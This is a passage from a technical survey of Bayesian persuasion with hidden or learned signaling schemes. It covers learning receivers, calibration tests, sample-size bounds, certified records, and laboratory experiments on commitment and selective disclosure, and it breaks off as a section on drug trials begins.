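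In Lin and Chen's payoff table, the sender gets −2 when the receiver plays M in state A, but their calculation and the table above both use 0. With −2, the sender's losses after signal 2 would cancel his gains after signal 1. He could still earn 1/2 by using a new signal for state A in the second half, since the receiver would soon learn to answer it with L.

### Checking forecasts against results

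In *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion*, Jain and Perchet (2024) let the receiver check the sender's track record. In each period the sender announces a probability for each state, and the receiver later sees which state occurred. She tests whether his forecasts are calibrated, so that, for example, it rains on about 70 percent of the days when he announced a 70 percent chance of rain. She acts on his next forecast as if it were correct if he passes, and he incurs a penalty if he fails. She needs no beliefs about him or about how the states arise.

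They prove that a sender who knows the true probabilities gets exactly the persuasion value if the states follow a stable random process and the penalty is large enough. In the courtroom example, the prosecutor could announce a "50 percent" chance of guilt for all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the innocent, and "0 percent" for the other 40. Each forecast matches the share of those defendants who are guilty, and he wins 60 of the 100 cases. If he announced "50 percent" for everyone, only 30 percent of them would be guilty, and he would incur the penalty.

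The proof uses the fact that a calibrated forecaster can make his forecasts vaguer than what he knows, by mixing cases with different probabilities, but never sharper. Suppose the true chance of rain is always either 80 or 20 percent. Forecasts of 60 and 40 percent are calibrated if he mixes the days in the right proportions, while forecasts of 100 and 0 percent are not. A signaling scheme gives a sender the same freedom. Calibration therefore protects the receiver from false claims but doesn't oblige the sender to tell her anything useful, and the judge still decides only 70 cases in 100 correctly. In another example, a financial platform that profits when users spend more time on it does best to announce chances of 15 and 85 percent when it knows that the true ones are 5 and 95.

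Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved in 1998 that a forecaster can make calibrated forecasts for any sequence of states, even without knowing how it arises. But calibration isn't enough to persuade. If 30 percent of defendants are guilty, a prosecutor who can't tell the guilty from the innocent could announce "30 percent" for everyone and be perfectly calibrated, but he would lose every case.

Jain and Perchet then replace the test with a mean-based learner and find, as Lin and Chen did independently, that the sender can guarantee himself the persuasion value and sometimes more. Jain and Perchet allow states that depend on earlier ones and a sender who knows only the current probabilities. Lin and Chen assume independent states that the sender observes, but they also calculate how fast the payoffs converge and prove the limit on the sender's payoff when the receiver has no swap regret.

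In Jain and Perchet's example, the chance that the state is 1 is equally likely to be 20 or 80 percent, and the best scheme earns the sender 2 per period. He announces "low" and "high" truthfully for the first half of the periods, then swaps them. A mean-based receiver keeps her old response to "low" for the first eleventh of the second half. By then, the state has been 1 in a quarter of all the periods in which he announced "low", so she switches to the action that is best when the chance of state 1 is between 25 and 50 percent, although the chance after "low" is now 80 percent. The sender averages 34/11 per period in the second half and 28/11, or about 2.55, overall.

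A receiver who tested for calibration would have caught the sender, because if "low" had stood for an announced 20 percent, state 1 would have followed it half of the time by the end. According to Jain and Perchet, it is still an open question which statistical tests would go further and make it best for the sender to announce exactly what he knows.

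## Finite samples and simulations: how much data the receiver needs

The sender in section 6 could change his scheme at any time, and the guarantees there hold for even the least convenient learning rule. Sharper numbers are possible if the sender keeps to one scheme. Suppose the prosecutor uses the same hidden scheme in every case, and the judge estimates it by counting how often each label turned out to be right. Probine, Karabag and Topcu (2025) study such receivers in *Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion*. Their motivating example is a city planner who issues safety alerts that people must learn to interpret from experience.

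### A judge who counts

Suppose the judge has learned the truth about 100 earlier defendants whom the prosecutor labelled "guilty", and she convicts the next one if at least 50 of them really were guilty. Under the textbook scheme, each of those labels was right with probability 0.5. The number of correct labels is binomial, so the chance of at least 50 is 0.54. This is slightly above one half because the judge also convicts on an exact tie, which happens 8 percent of the time. The prosecutor uses the label in 60 percent of cases, so he wins 0.6 × 0.54, or about 32 percent, of his cases instead of 60 percent.

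A longer record doesn't fix this. After 10,000 cases, the judge's estimate is usually within a percentage point of the truth, but the truth is exactly at her threshold. The prosecutor's payoff therefore falls toward 0.3, as in section 5, where she was equally likely to err either way.

If he mislabels 2/7 of the innocent instead of 3/7, the label is right 60 percent of the time and he uses it in half of his cases. The chance that at least 50 of the 100 earlier labels were right is now 0.983, and he wins 0.49 of his cases. In general, if the posterior after "guilty" is q and the judge has seen n earlier cases with that label, his payoff is

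(0.3/q) × P(at least n/2 successes in n trials with success probability q).

A higher q makes the label rarer but the judge more likely to believe it. The table gives the q that best balances these two effects for records of different lengths.

| Earlier "guilty" cases the judge has seen | Payoff of the textbook scheme | Best posterior to aim for | Share of the innocent labelled "guilty" at that posterior | Payoff of the best scheme | Judge's correct decisions in 100, best scheme |
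|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.374 | 0.628 | 25% | 0.419 | 81 |
| 100 | 0.324 | 0.584 | 31% | 0.495 | 78 |
| 1,000 | 0.308 | 0.536 | 37% | 0.554 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 0.302 | 0.514 | 41% | 0.582 | 72 |
| She knows the scheme | 0.600 | 0.500 | 43% | 0.600 | 70 |

The prosecutor's best margin above 0.5 shrinks from 0.128 to 0.014 as the record grows from 10 cases to 10,000. The judge's typical error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/√n, so the margin rises from about 0.8 standard errors to about 2.7. The prosecutor chooses this relatively larger margin because he gives up fewer convictions for each standard error of safety when the record is long.

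His shortfall from 0.6 falls about sixfold when the record grows from 100 cases to 10,000. For the worst-case learners in section 6, a hundredfold increase in data reduces the shortfall only about threefold. The counting judge's errors are random, while the worst-case learner's errors hurt the sender as much as her regret allows.

The judge's rule is statistically reasonable, because a Bayesian with a uniform prior over the label's accuracy would convict on exactly the same counts. After seeing g guilty defendants among n, the Bayesian would put the chance that the next label is right at (g + 1)/(n + 2), which is at least 0.5 exactly when g is at least n/2. The judge does not consider the prosecutor's motive. If she reasoned her way to certainty about his scheme, she would ignore the record, and he could then mislabel everyone, as in the courtroom version of Bagwell's game in section 2.

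Muthukumar and Sahai (2019), in *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation*, had already found the same pattern in games where a leader commits to a random strategy and the follower sees only N of his moves. They prove, for leaders with two moves, that if the ideal strategy lies on a jump in the leader's payoff, playing it earns less than the ideal payoff by a fixed amount, however large N becomes. In one of their examples, the ideal payoff is 1/2 but the ideal strategy earns about 0 on average. If the leader instead shifts his strategy slightly into the region where the follower responds as he wants, his shortfall from the ideal payoff shrinks at a rate close to 1/√N.

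Muthukumar and Sahai also asked whether the leader could profit from the follower's errors. He sometimes can when N is small. In a game where the leader's ideal payoff is 1/2, he averages 3/4 if the follower has seen only one move, because half of the time she draws a wrong conclusion that benefits him. But they prove that the gain is at most of order 1/√N, so once the follower has seen many moves, the leader can gain little by making his strategy hard to learn.

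### How a longer record can hurt the judge

In the table, the judge makes fewer correct decisions as her record grows. A longer record would help her if the scheme stayed the same, but it also lets the prosecutor keep a smaller margin, so he labels more innocent people "guilty". In *Frequentist Persuasion*, a preliminary draft, Sood and Best (2025) prove that the scheme in the prosecutor's problem is most honest at some finite sample size. As the record grows, the prosecutor's best mislabelling rate eventually climbs toward 3/7 from below, so it must be lowest at some finite record length.

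They also prove that, as the record grows, the best scheme and its payoff converge to the textbook ones, even though the textbook scheme itself never comes close to its textbook payoff. The best schemes keep a slight margin, like the 0.501 scheme in section 1, which shrinks to zero. The results hold for simple counting and for any other estimate that approaches the truth with roughly normal errors. They also hold for a judge who sees only noisy evidence of guilt, such as the outcome of appeals, provided she knows how noisy it is.

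A judge who has seen only two earlier cases convicts if either defendant was guilty. The prosecutor's best scheme is then to label everyone "guilty", which wins him 51 percent of cases. The judge decides only about half of the cases correctly, whereas she would be right in 70 percent of them if she ignored him and always acquitted.

Sood and Best argue that scarce data can also make a sender reveal less when he and the receiver want exactly the same thing, because the receiver has to learn what every extra signal means. The idea is plausible, but their worked example, with four equally likely states and a receiver who has seen four past cases, doesn't support it. Under the example's payoffs, full disclosure is worth about 0.76, not the −0.09 given in the draft, so it beats the uninformative signal, which is worth 0.11.

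### A bound on the sender's loss

Probine and colleagues ask how much any sender loses when a counting receiver replaces one who knows the scheme. Their receiver starts with one example of each signal, then counts as the judge does and learns the true state after every round. If the sender's payoffs lie between 0 and 1, his expected loss at round k is at most

Σ √(p(s)/k) × ν(s)/d(s),

with the sum running over signals. Here p(s) is the probability of signal s. The term ν(s) measures how random the state remains after the signal, and equals the square root of Σ y(1 − y), where y runs over the posterior probabilities of the states. The term d(s) is the distance from the posterior to the nearest belief at which the receiver would be indifferent between her action and another one.

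The proof goes through four steps:

1. The sender loses something only if the receiver's estimate leads her to a different action, and then he loses at most 1.
2. Her estimate can do that only if it is at least d(s) away from the true posterior. By Markov's inequality, the probability of this is at most her average error divided by d(s).
3. If she has seen the signal h times, her average error is at most ν(s)/√h.
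4. By round k she has seen the signal about k × p(s) times, which puts her average error at or below ν(s)/√(k p(s)). Multiplying by p(s), the probability that the signal comes up, and dividing by d(s) gives the term in the sum.

More signals raise the bound because the receiver sees fewer examples of each one. If all signals are equally likely and have the same ratio of ν to d, the bound is √(number of signals/k) × ν/d, so twice as many signals require twice as many rounds to keep the bound the same. Signals that reveal the state add nothing to the bound, since ν is then zero and the receiver learns what they mean from a single example. An honest prosecutor therefore gets his payoff of 0.3 almost at once. The bound is infinite when a posterior lies on a decision boundary, which is consistent with the failure of the textbook scheme.

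Karabag, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *When Should a Leader Act Suboptimally?*, proved an earlier version of this bound for a leader who has no private information and repeats the same random strategy. Their example is an autonomous car that repeatedly meets the same pedestrian. If the pedestrian knew the car's strategy, the car would do best to stop just over half the time. The pedestrian would then wait, and the car's average payoff would be about 1 per meeting. But a pedestrian who has met the car only once and saw it drive on expects it to do so again and steps out. The car then has to make an emergency stop, with a payoff of −8, which brings its average payoff at the second meeting to −1.5. A car that always stopped would have a payoff of 0, and the pedestrian would learn its strategy after one meeting.

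In the courtroom only the label "guilty" contributes to the bound, and its term is √(p/k) × √(q(1 − q))/(q − 0.5). For the scheme with a posterior of 0.6, the bound on the loss after 200 rounds, or about 100 "guilty" labels, is 0.24, while the actual loss is about 0.01. Most of the gap comes from Markov's inequality, which greatly overestimates how often large errors occur. Karabag and colleagues give a version of the bound for their setting in which the loss falls exponentially with the number of rounds, as long as the margin stays fixed.

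The bound also yields a sample requirement. Suppose the sender wants to come within ε of U*. He can choose a scheme that would fall short by ε/2 if the receiver knew it, and then wait until her errors cost him at most another ε/2. Setting the bound equal to ε/2 and solving for k gives

k ≥ 4 × (Σ √p(s) × ν(s)/d(s))² / ε².

Probine and colleagues print the formula with the sum in the denominator instead. This appears to be a misprint, because it would mean that the receiver needs less data when signals are noisier or margins are smaller, which contradicts their own bound.

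To get within 0.1 of 0.6, for example, the prosecutor can choose a scheme worth 0.55, with a posterior of 0.545. The sum is then about 8.1, and the requirement is about 26,000 rounds. The inverted formula, with the same factor of 4, gives six rounds. The true number, calculated from the binomial distribution, is a little under 400.

The requirement also grows faster than its ε² suggests. To come closer to U*, the prosecutor has to choose a scheme with a smaller margin, so d shrinks in proportion to ε and the number of rounds in the bound grows as 1/ε⁴. The number he actually needs grows roughly as 1/ε², as the table of best margins shows. Karabag and colleagues prove that 1/ε² growth is unavoidable in at least one game with two actions for each player. In that game, a leader whose strategy is within ε of the ideal still loses at least ε to the follower's errors until the follower has seen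 roughly 1/(32ε²) of the leader's moves.

### The flower game

The receiver can easily learn the signaling scheme in a courtroom example with two labels. But the amount of data needed can grow sharply with the number of states, as Probine and colleagues show with a family of problems they call flower games.

There are n equally likely states. The receiver bets on one of them and wins 1 if she is right. She may add a side bet against one other state, which pays her a small sum τ for certain but costs her 1 if that state occurs. She therefore adds a side bet whenever some other state has a probability below τ. The sender gets 1 if the receiver bets on the right state without a side bet, and 0 otherwise. Probine and colleagues set τ at 1/(2(n − 1)).

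If the receiver knows the scheme, the sender does best with n equally frequent signals. Signal i raises the probability of state i to 1/2 and leaves each other state with probability exactly τ. The receiver then bets on state i with no side bet, and the sender's payoff is 1/2. With four states, the posterior after each signal is 1/2 for one state and 1/6 for each of the rest. Every posterior lies on n − 1 decision boundaries, one for each state she might bet against. If even one of these states appears slightly too rarely in her records, the sender gets nothing.

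A sender who wants to stay within ε of 1/2 can raise the probability of each unlikely state to only about ε/n above τ. To estimate a probability near 1/(2n) that precisely, the receiver has to see the signal roughly n/ε² times, ignoring constants. Each of the n signals comes up in only one round out of n, so she needs roughly n²/ε² rounds, or n⁴ when ε = 1/n.

Probine and colleagues prove that this is a lower limit for every scheme that would be within ε of the best if the receiver knew it. In general, the number of rounds must be at least of order n/(ε²(ε + 1/n)). For each signal, they find a second posterior so close to the real one that telling them apart takes many samples, but in which some state's probability is just below τ. If the second posterior were the real one, the receiver's records would lead her to add a side bet at least a quarter of the time, which limits the sender's payoff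 to roughly 3/8. Until the receiver has enough data to distinguish the two posteriors, the sender can't do much better than 3/8 under the real one either.

They compare this with a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a random strategy over n actions and there is no hidden state. The follower has the same bets and payoffs as the receiver in the flower game, with the leader's actions in place of the states. The leader's best strategy is to play one action half of the time and split the rest equally among the others, which is the same distribution as one of the sender's posteriors. At accuracy 1/n, order n³ log n rounds are enough. Every round adds to the follower's knowledge of the one distribution she has to learn, whereas the receiver in the flower game has n distributions to learn and gets information about only one of them each round.

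The comparison concerns growth rates and is of little use for problems of ordinary size. With the constants in the two proofs, persuasion requires at least about n⁴/33,000 rounds, while 16n³ log(2n) rounds are enough for the Stackelberg game. The first number exceeds the second only when n is above roughly nine million. The constants are not meant to be tight, so the real difference presumably appears at much smaller n.

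### Searching for schemes that are easy to learn

A sender who knows that the receiver is counting wants the scheme with the highest payoff after k rounds. Computing that payoff exactly means summing over every set of counts she might have. The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states, so Probine and colleagues try two shortcuts.

One method is a gradient search. The computer represents the scheme as a table of joint probabilities of states and recommended actions, simulates many receivers' records, and estimates how a small change in each entry would change the sender's payoff. It then adjusts the table slightly in the best direction and repeats, allowing only recommendations that a fully informed receiver would follow.

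The other shortcut avoids simulated records by replacing the counting receiver with one who knows the scheme but chooses noisily, taking each action with a probability proportional to exp(λ × its expected payoff). A low λ makes her choices very erratic, and an infinite λ gives the standard model. Since she errs most often near her decision boundaries, the best scheme against her keeps its posteriors away from them. Because she is only a substitute for the counting receiver, the researchers then test the resulting schemes on counting receivers.

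They first ran both methods on the flower game with four states. The gradient search did better up to about 300 rounds. It found schemes that concentrate the sender's payoff in fewer signals, which the receiver can learn quickly, but that give a lower payoff in the long run. Beyond about 300 rounds the noisy-receiver method did well. Lower values of λ gave better results with few rounds and worse results with many, but this pattern broke down below 30, where λ distorted the problem too much. The textbook scheme did badly at every sample size because all its posteriors are on the boundary.

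The researchers then generated 100 random problems with four states, four actions and payoffs drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They tested only the noisy-receiver method because the gradient search was too slow. The same trade-off appeared, and the textbook schemes again did worse throughout. But the averages cover only about 60 of the problems, because the computation failed to converge on the rest for at least one value of λ. If learning is also hardest in the excluded problems, the averages overstate how well the method performs.

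The last simulation uses the city planner example again. A map has 40 places, and one of 20 equally likely incidents affects 10 of them each day. Visitors want to be near the center but outside the affected area. The planner wants them as far from the incident as possible, so both sides want visitors to avoid the incident but disagree about how far away they should go. With 100 rounds of experience, the gradient search found a scheme in which the planner's whole payoff comes from two signals, compared with four in the textbook scheme. It also made the visitors' best destination more clearly better than their second-best. The result illustrates the two ways of making a scheme learnable, but it comes from a single map with simulated visitors, so it is not an estimate of how much a real planner would gain.

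### Certified records when the scheme binds only sometimes

In the models so far, the receiver knew that a single rule produced all the signals. Zhang and Li drop this assumption. In their model, the installed rule binds only with probability ρ, as in section 3, and the receiver doesn't know the rule either. She has a finite list of possible environments, each specifying a rule and the sender's preferences and behavior when the rule doesn't bind, and she assigns a probability to each.

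A trusted certifier publishes N past recommendations together with the true states. The sender has no influence on this sample, and nobody receives a payoff while it accumulates. A new case then arrives, and the receiver has to act.

The judge can learn only the overall mixture of rule and discretion from the sample. Suppose ρ is 0.8 and the records show that 2/7 of innocent defendants were labeled "guilty". In 100 cases, 70 of them with innocent defendants, that is 20 false accusations. They could come from a strict rulebook that mislabels 3/28 of the innocent (6 cases) and a prosecutor who accuses everyone when he is free (14 cases). They could also come from a lax rulebook that mislabels 5/14 of the innocent and a prosecutor who is honest when free. If the judge considers both combinations possible, no amount of certified data will distinguish them.

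She doesn't need to tell them apart, because her posterior after "guilty" is 0.6 in both cases. As with the clerk's coin in section 2, her verdict depends only on the mixture. Zhang and Li show that if each entry on the list produces a different mixture, she can eventually identify the entry from the sample, and with it the hidden rule and the sender's behavior. Without a list, the same mixture can usually be decomposed in infinitely many ways.

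Learning the mixture is not enough for an equilibrium, since the free sender must also be willing to behave as the receiver expects. Zhang and Li add a public test in which the receiver updates her probabilities for the entries on the list and uses them to average the entries' mixtures. If following every recommendation that might occur is then at least as good for her as any alternative, the communication channel opens. If not, it stays closed and she acts on her prior.

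After any sample that passes the test, it is an exact equilibrium for the receiver to follow the sender's recommendation. The test guarantees that following is optimal for her. The sender can't do better either, because by assumption the entries on the list have him recommend one of his favorite actions for the state whenever he is free, and she takes that action.

The number of records the receiver needs depends mainly on how different the possible environments look. Zhang and Li's illustration has two states and two equally likely environments. The recommendation matches the state 85 percent of the time in the true environment and 35 percent of the time in the other. The receiver wants to match the state, and the test requires that following the recommendation beat the alternative by at least 0.35. Their theorem guarantees that a sample of 36 records passes with 95 percent probability,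 but an exact binomial calculation shows 10 are enough.

If she has no list and judges each recommendation only by its frequencies, as the counting judge does, the guarantee for that method requires about 330 records at the same confidence. Part of this difference comes from slack in the bounds, and part from how much she knows before she starts. Someone who is sure that the truth is one of two very different possibilities can tell which it is from a handful of cases.

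The test can fail at every sample size if a false entry on the list allows a recommendation that never occurs in the true environment. That entry keeps a tiny probability however long the sample, and the test covers every recommendation that has any chance of appearing. If this recommendation did appear, it would prove that the entry was right, and following it might then be a mistake. Zhang and Li rule this out by assuming that all entries use the same set of recommendations.

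Their other assumptions are harder to meet in practice. The true environment must be on the list, and it must not change between the sample and the new case. Someone has to install the rule, and the model does not explain why a sender would agree to it. The certifier must also know the environment well enough to reproduce it. If the prosecutor could influence which past cases the judge saw, or behaved well only while the certifier was watching, the sample would misrepresent how he behaves in her case.

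## Laboratory experiments and clinical trial records

Every receiver so far has followed a rule, whether Bayes' formula, a count of past cases or a learning algorithm. People follow such rules only roughly, and senders may not see how commitment could help them. The 2022 experiment by Fréchette and colleagues, mentioned in section 3, tests both senders and receivers by putting a visible scheme and a hidden one into the same game.

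### A visible scheme and a secret revision

An urn holds one red ball and two blue ones. The computer draws a ball and the receiver guesses its color. She earns $2 if she is right, and the sender earns $2 if she guesses red, whatever the color. This is the courtroom example with "red" in place of "guilty" and a prior of 1/3 instead of 0.3. The sender's best visible scheme always labels a red ball "red" and labels a blue ball "red" half the time. The receiver's posterior probability of a red ball after seeing "red" is 1/2, and if she then guesses red, the sender earns the $2 in two-thirds of rounds on average.

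Each round goes as follows:

1. The sender sets a scheme by moving sliders that fix how often each color leads to the message "red", "blue" or a blank. The receiver sees this scheme.
2. The sender learns the color and can secretly change the part of the scheme that applies to it.
3. The computer draws the message from the announced scheme with probability ρ and from the secret revision otherwise. The receiver, who knows ρ, states her guess for each possible message.

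Fréchette and colleagues ran the game with ρ at 0.2, 0.8 and 1, with no revision when ρ was 1. In half of the versions the messages were verifiable, meaning that the computer blocked false ones. A sender with a blue ball could send "blue" or a blank, but not "red". The subjects were 384 students at New York University. Each played 25 rounds of one version, always in the same role, with a new partner drawn at random every time and full feedback after each round. The analysis uses the last ten rounds.

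Verifiability reverses the predicted effect of commitment, which makes the test demanding. When messages are unverifiable, a sender who can revise will call every ball "red". At ρ = 0.2 these revisions produce four messages in five, so the receiver should ignore all messages. At ρ = 0.8 the sender can compensate by announcing a scheme that mislabels 3/8 of the blue balls instead of half, by the reasoning in section 3.

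When messages are verifiable, a fully committed sender does best by sending a blank for every red ball and half of the blue ones. A sender who can revise will show a red ball, so a blank suggests a blue one, and at low ρ the receiver learns the ball's color. More commitment should mean less information when messages are verifiable and more when they are not.

The researchers measure information by the correlation between the ball's color and the guesses a perfect Bayesian would make from the messages. The correlation is 0 if the messages are useless and 1 if they reveal the color. The predicted share of red guesses in the table is calculated from the equilibrium strategies.

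| Messages | ρ | Predicted share of red guesses | Predicted information score | Measured score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Unverifiable | 0.8 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| Unverifiable | 1 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | 0.2 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Verifiable | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| Verifiable | 1 | 2/3 | 0.50 | 0.77 |

Both trends are in the predicted direction. The first row comes closest to an unseen scheme, and there the messages carried no usable information, as the theory predicts. Senders announced fairly informative schemes at ρ = 0.2, with an average score of 0.48, but their revisions scored 0.00 and outweighed them. At ρ = 0.8, the same people behaved very differently in the two stages. With unverifiable messages, their announced schemes scored 0.43 and their revisions 0.02. With verifiable messages, the scores were 0.83 and 0.99.

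### Commitment blindness

The sizes of the effects fit the theory much less well. At ρ = 1 the two kinds of message should lead to the same outcome, but senders scored 0.77 with verifiable messages and 0.34 with unverifiable ones. Fréchette and colleagues attribute most of this gap to "commitment blind" senders, who choose their binding scheme as if it were not binding.

When messages are unverifiable, such a sender plans to say "red" about every ball, so the message reveals nothing about the color. When messages are verifiable, the same sender plans to show every red ball and send a blank for every blue one, which reveals the color every time. The mistake therefore lowers the score when messages are unverifiable and raises it when they are verifiable.

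The researchers looked for such people in the versions with ρ = 0.8, where they could observe the same sender with and without commitment. A clustering algorithm sorted the senders' strategies into four groups for each kind of message.

| At ρ = 0.8 | Unverifiable messages | Verifiable messages |
|---|---|---|
| Share of strategies close to the prediction | 46%, score 0.51 | 23%, score 0.57 |
| Share that look commitment blind | 30%, score 0.01 | 33%, score 0.94 |

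The remaining strategies came from senders who seemed reluctant to lie, senders who responded to commitment but hid too little, and some who followed no clear pattern. A typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80 percent of the time.

Other explanations do worse. A dislike of lying would make senders more informative in both cases, so it can't produce a gap that opens in both directions. Generosity can't explain the gap either, because a blind sender with unverifiable messages earns the least she can, while the receiver does no better than by always guessing blue. If every sender had responded as well as possible to the receivers in the experiment, including their mistakes, the scores would have been 0.60 and 0.75, which accounts for only about a third of the gap. A statistical model that combines the observed types of sender with random errors reproduces 70 to 80 percent of it.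 Since that model takes the types from the data, separately for each kind of message, its fit shows that the account is consistent but doesn't explain why any senders are blind to commitment.

The experiment can't settle that last question. Some senders may have misunderstood what a binding scheme is, or expected receivers to believe "red" no matter what. Others may have entered in the first stage what they planned to do in the second. The first stage is also harder, since senders must give probabilities for colors that may not occur.

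Senders with unverifiable messages appear to say too little on the correlation score, but not on a second measure that Fréchette and colleagues report. The correlation score is zero for a scheme that leaves the receiver's posterior just below 1/2, even though she has learned something from it. The second measure is the average posterior for red when the ball is red minus the average when it is blue. On this measure, senders with unverifiable messages reached 0.24 at ρ = 0.8 and 0.30 at ρ = 1, where the theory predicts 0.25 for both. Senders with verifiable messages reached 0.69 at ρ = 1, where the prediction is also 0.25. So the evidence that people reveal too much when they can't lie is stronger than the evidence that they reveal too little when they can.

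### Receivers who can see the scheme

Receivers understood when the announced scheme mattered. Fréchette and colleagues calculated the posterior that receivers should hold if the announced scheme always produced the message. At ρ = 1, receivers guessed red much more often when this posterior was high. At ρ = 0.2, it barely affected their guesses, which was the correct response because the announced scheme probably hadn't produced the message.

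But people who know a scheme don't necessarily use it well. *Supplement to "Rules and Commitment in Communication"* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) describes a simpler version of the experiment with 70 subjects, full commitment and only the messages "red" and "blue". Receivers guessed red 57 percent of the time when the posterior for red was above 1/2 and 11 percent of the time when it was below 1/2. A Bayesian would always guess red in the first case and never in the second. The wording of the message also affected their guesses. When the posterior was at least 1/2, they guessed red 62 percent of the time if the message was "red" and 38 percent if it was "blue".

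Nearly nine in ten of these receivers followed a personal threshold in more than 80 percent of their guesses, guessing red whenever the posterior exceeded it. The thresholds varied widely, though, and only a quarter of the receivers came within five percentage points of a Bayesian's behavior. When receivers vary this much, as the judges in section 1 do, the sender gains less from targeting an exact posterior.

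The textbook scheme, which leaves the receiver exactly indifferent, loses the most. In the 2019 version of their paper, Fréchette and colleagues compare their results with two other early experiments. Nguyen gave senders a short menu of schemes and 80 rounds of practice. Au and Li let senders choose the receiver's posterior directly, so she didn't have to apply Bayes' rule. In both, receivers with a posterior of exactly 0.5 did what the sender wanted only about half the time. If judges behaved like this, the prosecutor's 3/7 scheme would win him only 30 percent of his cases, as it did in section 5 with the judge who was equally likely to err either way.

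Senders can partly avoid this loss by leaving an obedience margin. The best reply to the receivers in the 2022 experiment had a score of 0.60 with unverifiable messages. If the sender labels every red ball "red" and a share y of the blue ones correctly, the score is √(y/(3 − 2y)), so a score of 0.60 means y = 0.63. She should mislabel 37 percent of the blue balls instead of half, which gives a posterior of 0.57 after "red". In section 5 the sender needed a margin because the receiver was slightly wrong about the scheme, but here she needs one even though the receiver sees the exact scheme.

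Another version in the supplement, with 72 subjects, cut the reward for a correct guess of red to 67 cents. This raised the receiver's threshold from 1/2 to 3/4, so the sender's best scheme now mislabeled only 1/6 of the blue balls. Senders revealed more, but their score on the second measure above rose only from 0.30 to 0.42, when it should have reached 0.63. Some senders chose a scheme that was about right for the old threshold but couldn't persuade a Bayesian with the new one.

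Receivers erred in opposite directions depending on how much they could rely on the scheme. With unverifiable messages and substantial commitment, they were generally too skeptical. At ρ = 0.2, every receiver who clearly departed from Bayesian behavior was gullible, guessing red on too little evidence. With receivers like these, the prosecutor's payoff would be below 0.6 under a known scheme and above zero under an unseen one, so he would gain less from being able to show his scheme than the theory predicts.

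### Evidence that someone has picked out

A hidden scheme can also be a rule for choosing which genuine results to show. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) gave the sender N pieces of true but noisy evidence about the state and let her show at most K of them. The sender wanted the receiver to choose as high a number as possible, while the receiver wanted to choose the number that matched the state. In equilibrium, the sender shows the K most favorable pieces. The receivers knew N and K but had to work out how the sender had chosen which pieces to show.

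Selection can help or hurt the receiver. For example, suppose a test comes out positive for 20 percent of guilty defendants and 1 percent of innocent ones. The prosecutor can show the judge one result, and the judge knows how many tests he ran.

| Tests the prosecutor ran | Guilty defendants with a positive result, of 30 | Innocent defendants with a positive result, of 70 | Judge's correct decisions in 100 |
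|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.7 | 75 |
| 10 | 27 | 7 | 90 |
| 50 | 30 | 28 | 72 |
| 500 | 30 | 70 | 70 (she ignores the result) |

With ten tests, the prosecutor has a good chance of finding something against a guilty defendant, but with 500 he can find something against almost anyone. Farina and colleagues prove more generally that the information reaching the receiver may rise with N at first but eventually falls to zero.

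The researchers ran six versions of the game, with K at 1 or 3 and N equal to K, 10 or 50. Senders mostly behaved as predicted and showed better evidence when they had more to choose from. A minority, whom they call deception averse, refused to show good evidence when the state was bad. This made the messages more informative than the theory predicts, especially when N was large.

As the number of pieces of evidence (N) grew, receivers discounted what they saw more heavily, but in every version they still chose numbers that were too high. They did fairly well with evidence that nobody had selected. They made larger errors when the sender had hidden evidence, and about equally large ones when she had selected it. Selection caused more error overall only because it was much more common. Receivers knew N, so ignorance of it can't explain why their choices were too high. They failed to think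 through what a sender with 50 pieces would do.

Earlier experiments by Jin and others, which Farina and colleagues cite, found the same weakness in a simpler setting. Receivers weren't suspicious enough of senders who showed nothing, so senders with bad news kept quiet. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes such receivers as partly ignoring the link between what the sender knows and what she decides to show.

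Shoppers also seem to infer too little from missing information. In the 2019 version of their paper, Fréchette and colleagues describe a study by Mathios of salad dressings in the United States. Before nutrition labels became compulsory, low-fat dressings carried them while a range of high-fat ones did not. When the law required labels on every dressing, sales of the fattiest ones fell. If shoppers had already taken a missing label as a sign of high fat, they would have learned little from the new labels.

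### Language models in place of players

*Information Bargaining* uses AI systems more to compute equilibria than as experimental subjects. Lin and colleagues treat persuasion as a negotiation in which the receiver can threaten to ignore the sender unless she gets a fair share of the gains. A judge might announce, for example, that she will acquit everyone unless the prosecutor's scheme is more honest than the 3/7 one. Lin and colleagues argue that much of the sender's payoff in the standard model comes from making the first and final offer, and less from his private information. To check this, they first gave several large language models standard problems with known solutions. They then asked the two that passed, GPT-o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to find the equilibria of persuasion problems, and the answers agreed with the bargaining theory. The receiver in these problems knows the scheme, so the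 study has no bearing on unseen schemes. The agreement is also weak evidence about how anyone would behave, since the models may have learned the solutions from textbooks.

### The limits of the laboratory evidence

The main experiment varies ρ, which changes both visibility and commitment, because a message from the secret revision comes from a scheme that the receiver cannot see and the sender is not bound by. In equilibrium the lack of commitment does no harm beyond that of invisibility, as section 2 showed, but it might matter to real people. A sender who must write a full scheme in advance might write a more honest one than a sender who decides case by case, even if nobody will read it. To separate the two effects, an experiment could have every sender write a binding scheme and show it to only half of the receivers. The difference between the senders' earnings in the two groups would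 measure the value of visibility to senders.

Subjects in these games also see the scheme as exact probabilities on a screen, so the experiments are a fair test of the standard model. But we can learn little from them about a judge who has to estimate an error rate from old cases, as in sections 5 and 7. Receivers get a new partner every round, so they can learn only how the average sender behaves, and no sender can build a reputation. The 25 rounds are also far too few to test the learning results in section 6, where senders may need thousands of rounds to get close to U*.

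The finding that should carry over best is that receivers still make errors when they have all the information they need. The Bayesian receiver is an idealization even when the scheme is visible, so a measured shortfall from U* doesn't show that the receiver didn't know the scheme.

### Drug trials

Outside the laboratory, theorists of hidden experiments most often cite medicine as an example. Dai and colleagues had drug companies in mind when they built the model of secret tests in section 4. The law requires companies to report all their trials, including those they run after a drug is approved, but they sometimes delay or conceal results, particularly from trials they hadn't yet registered.

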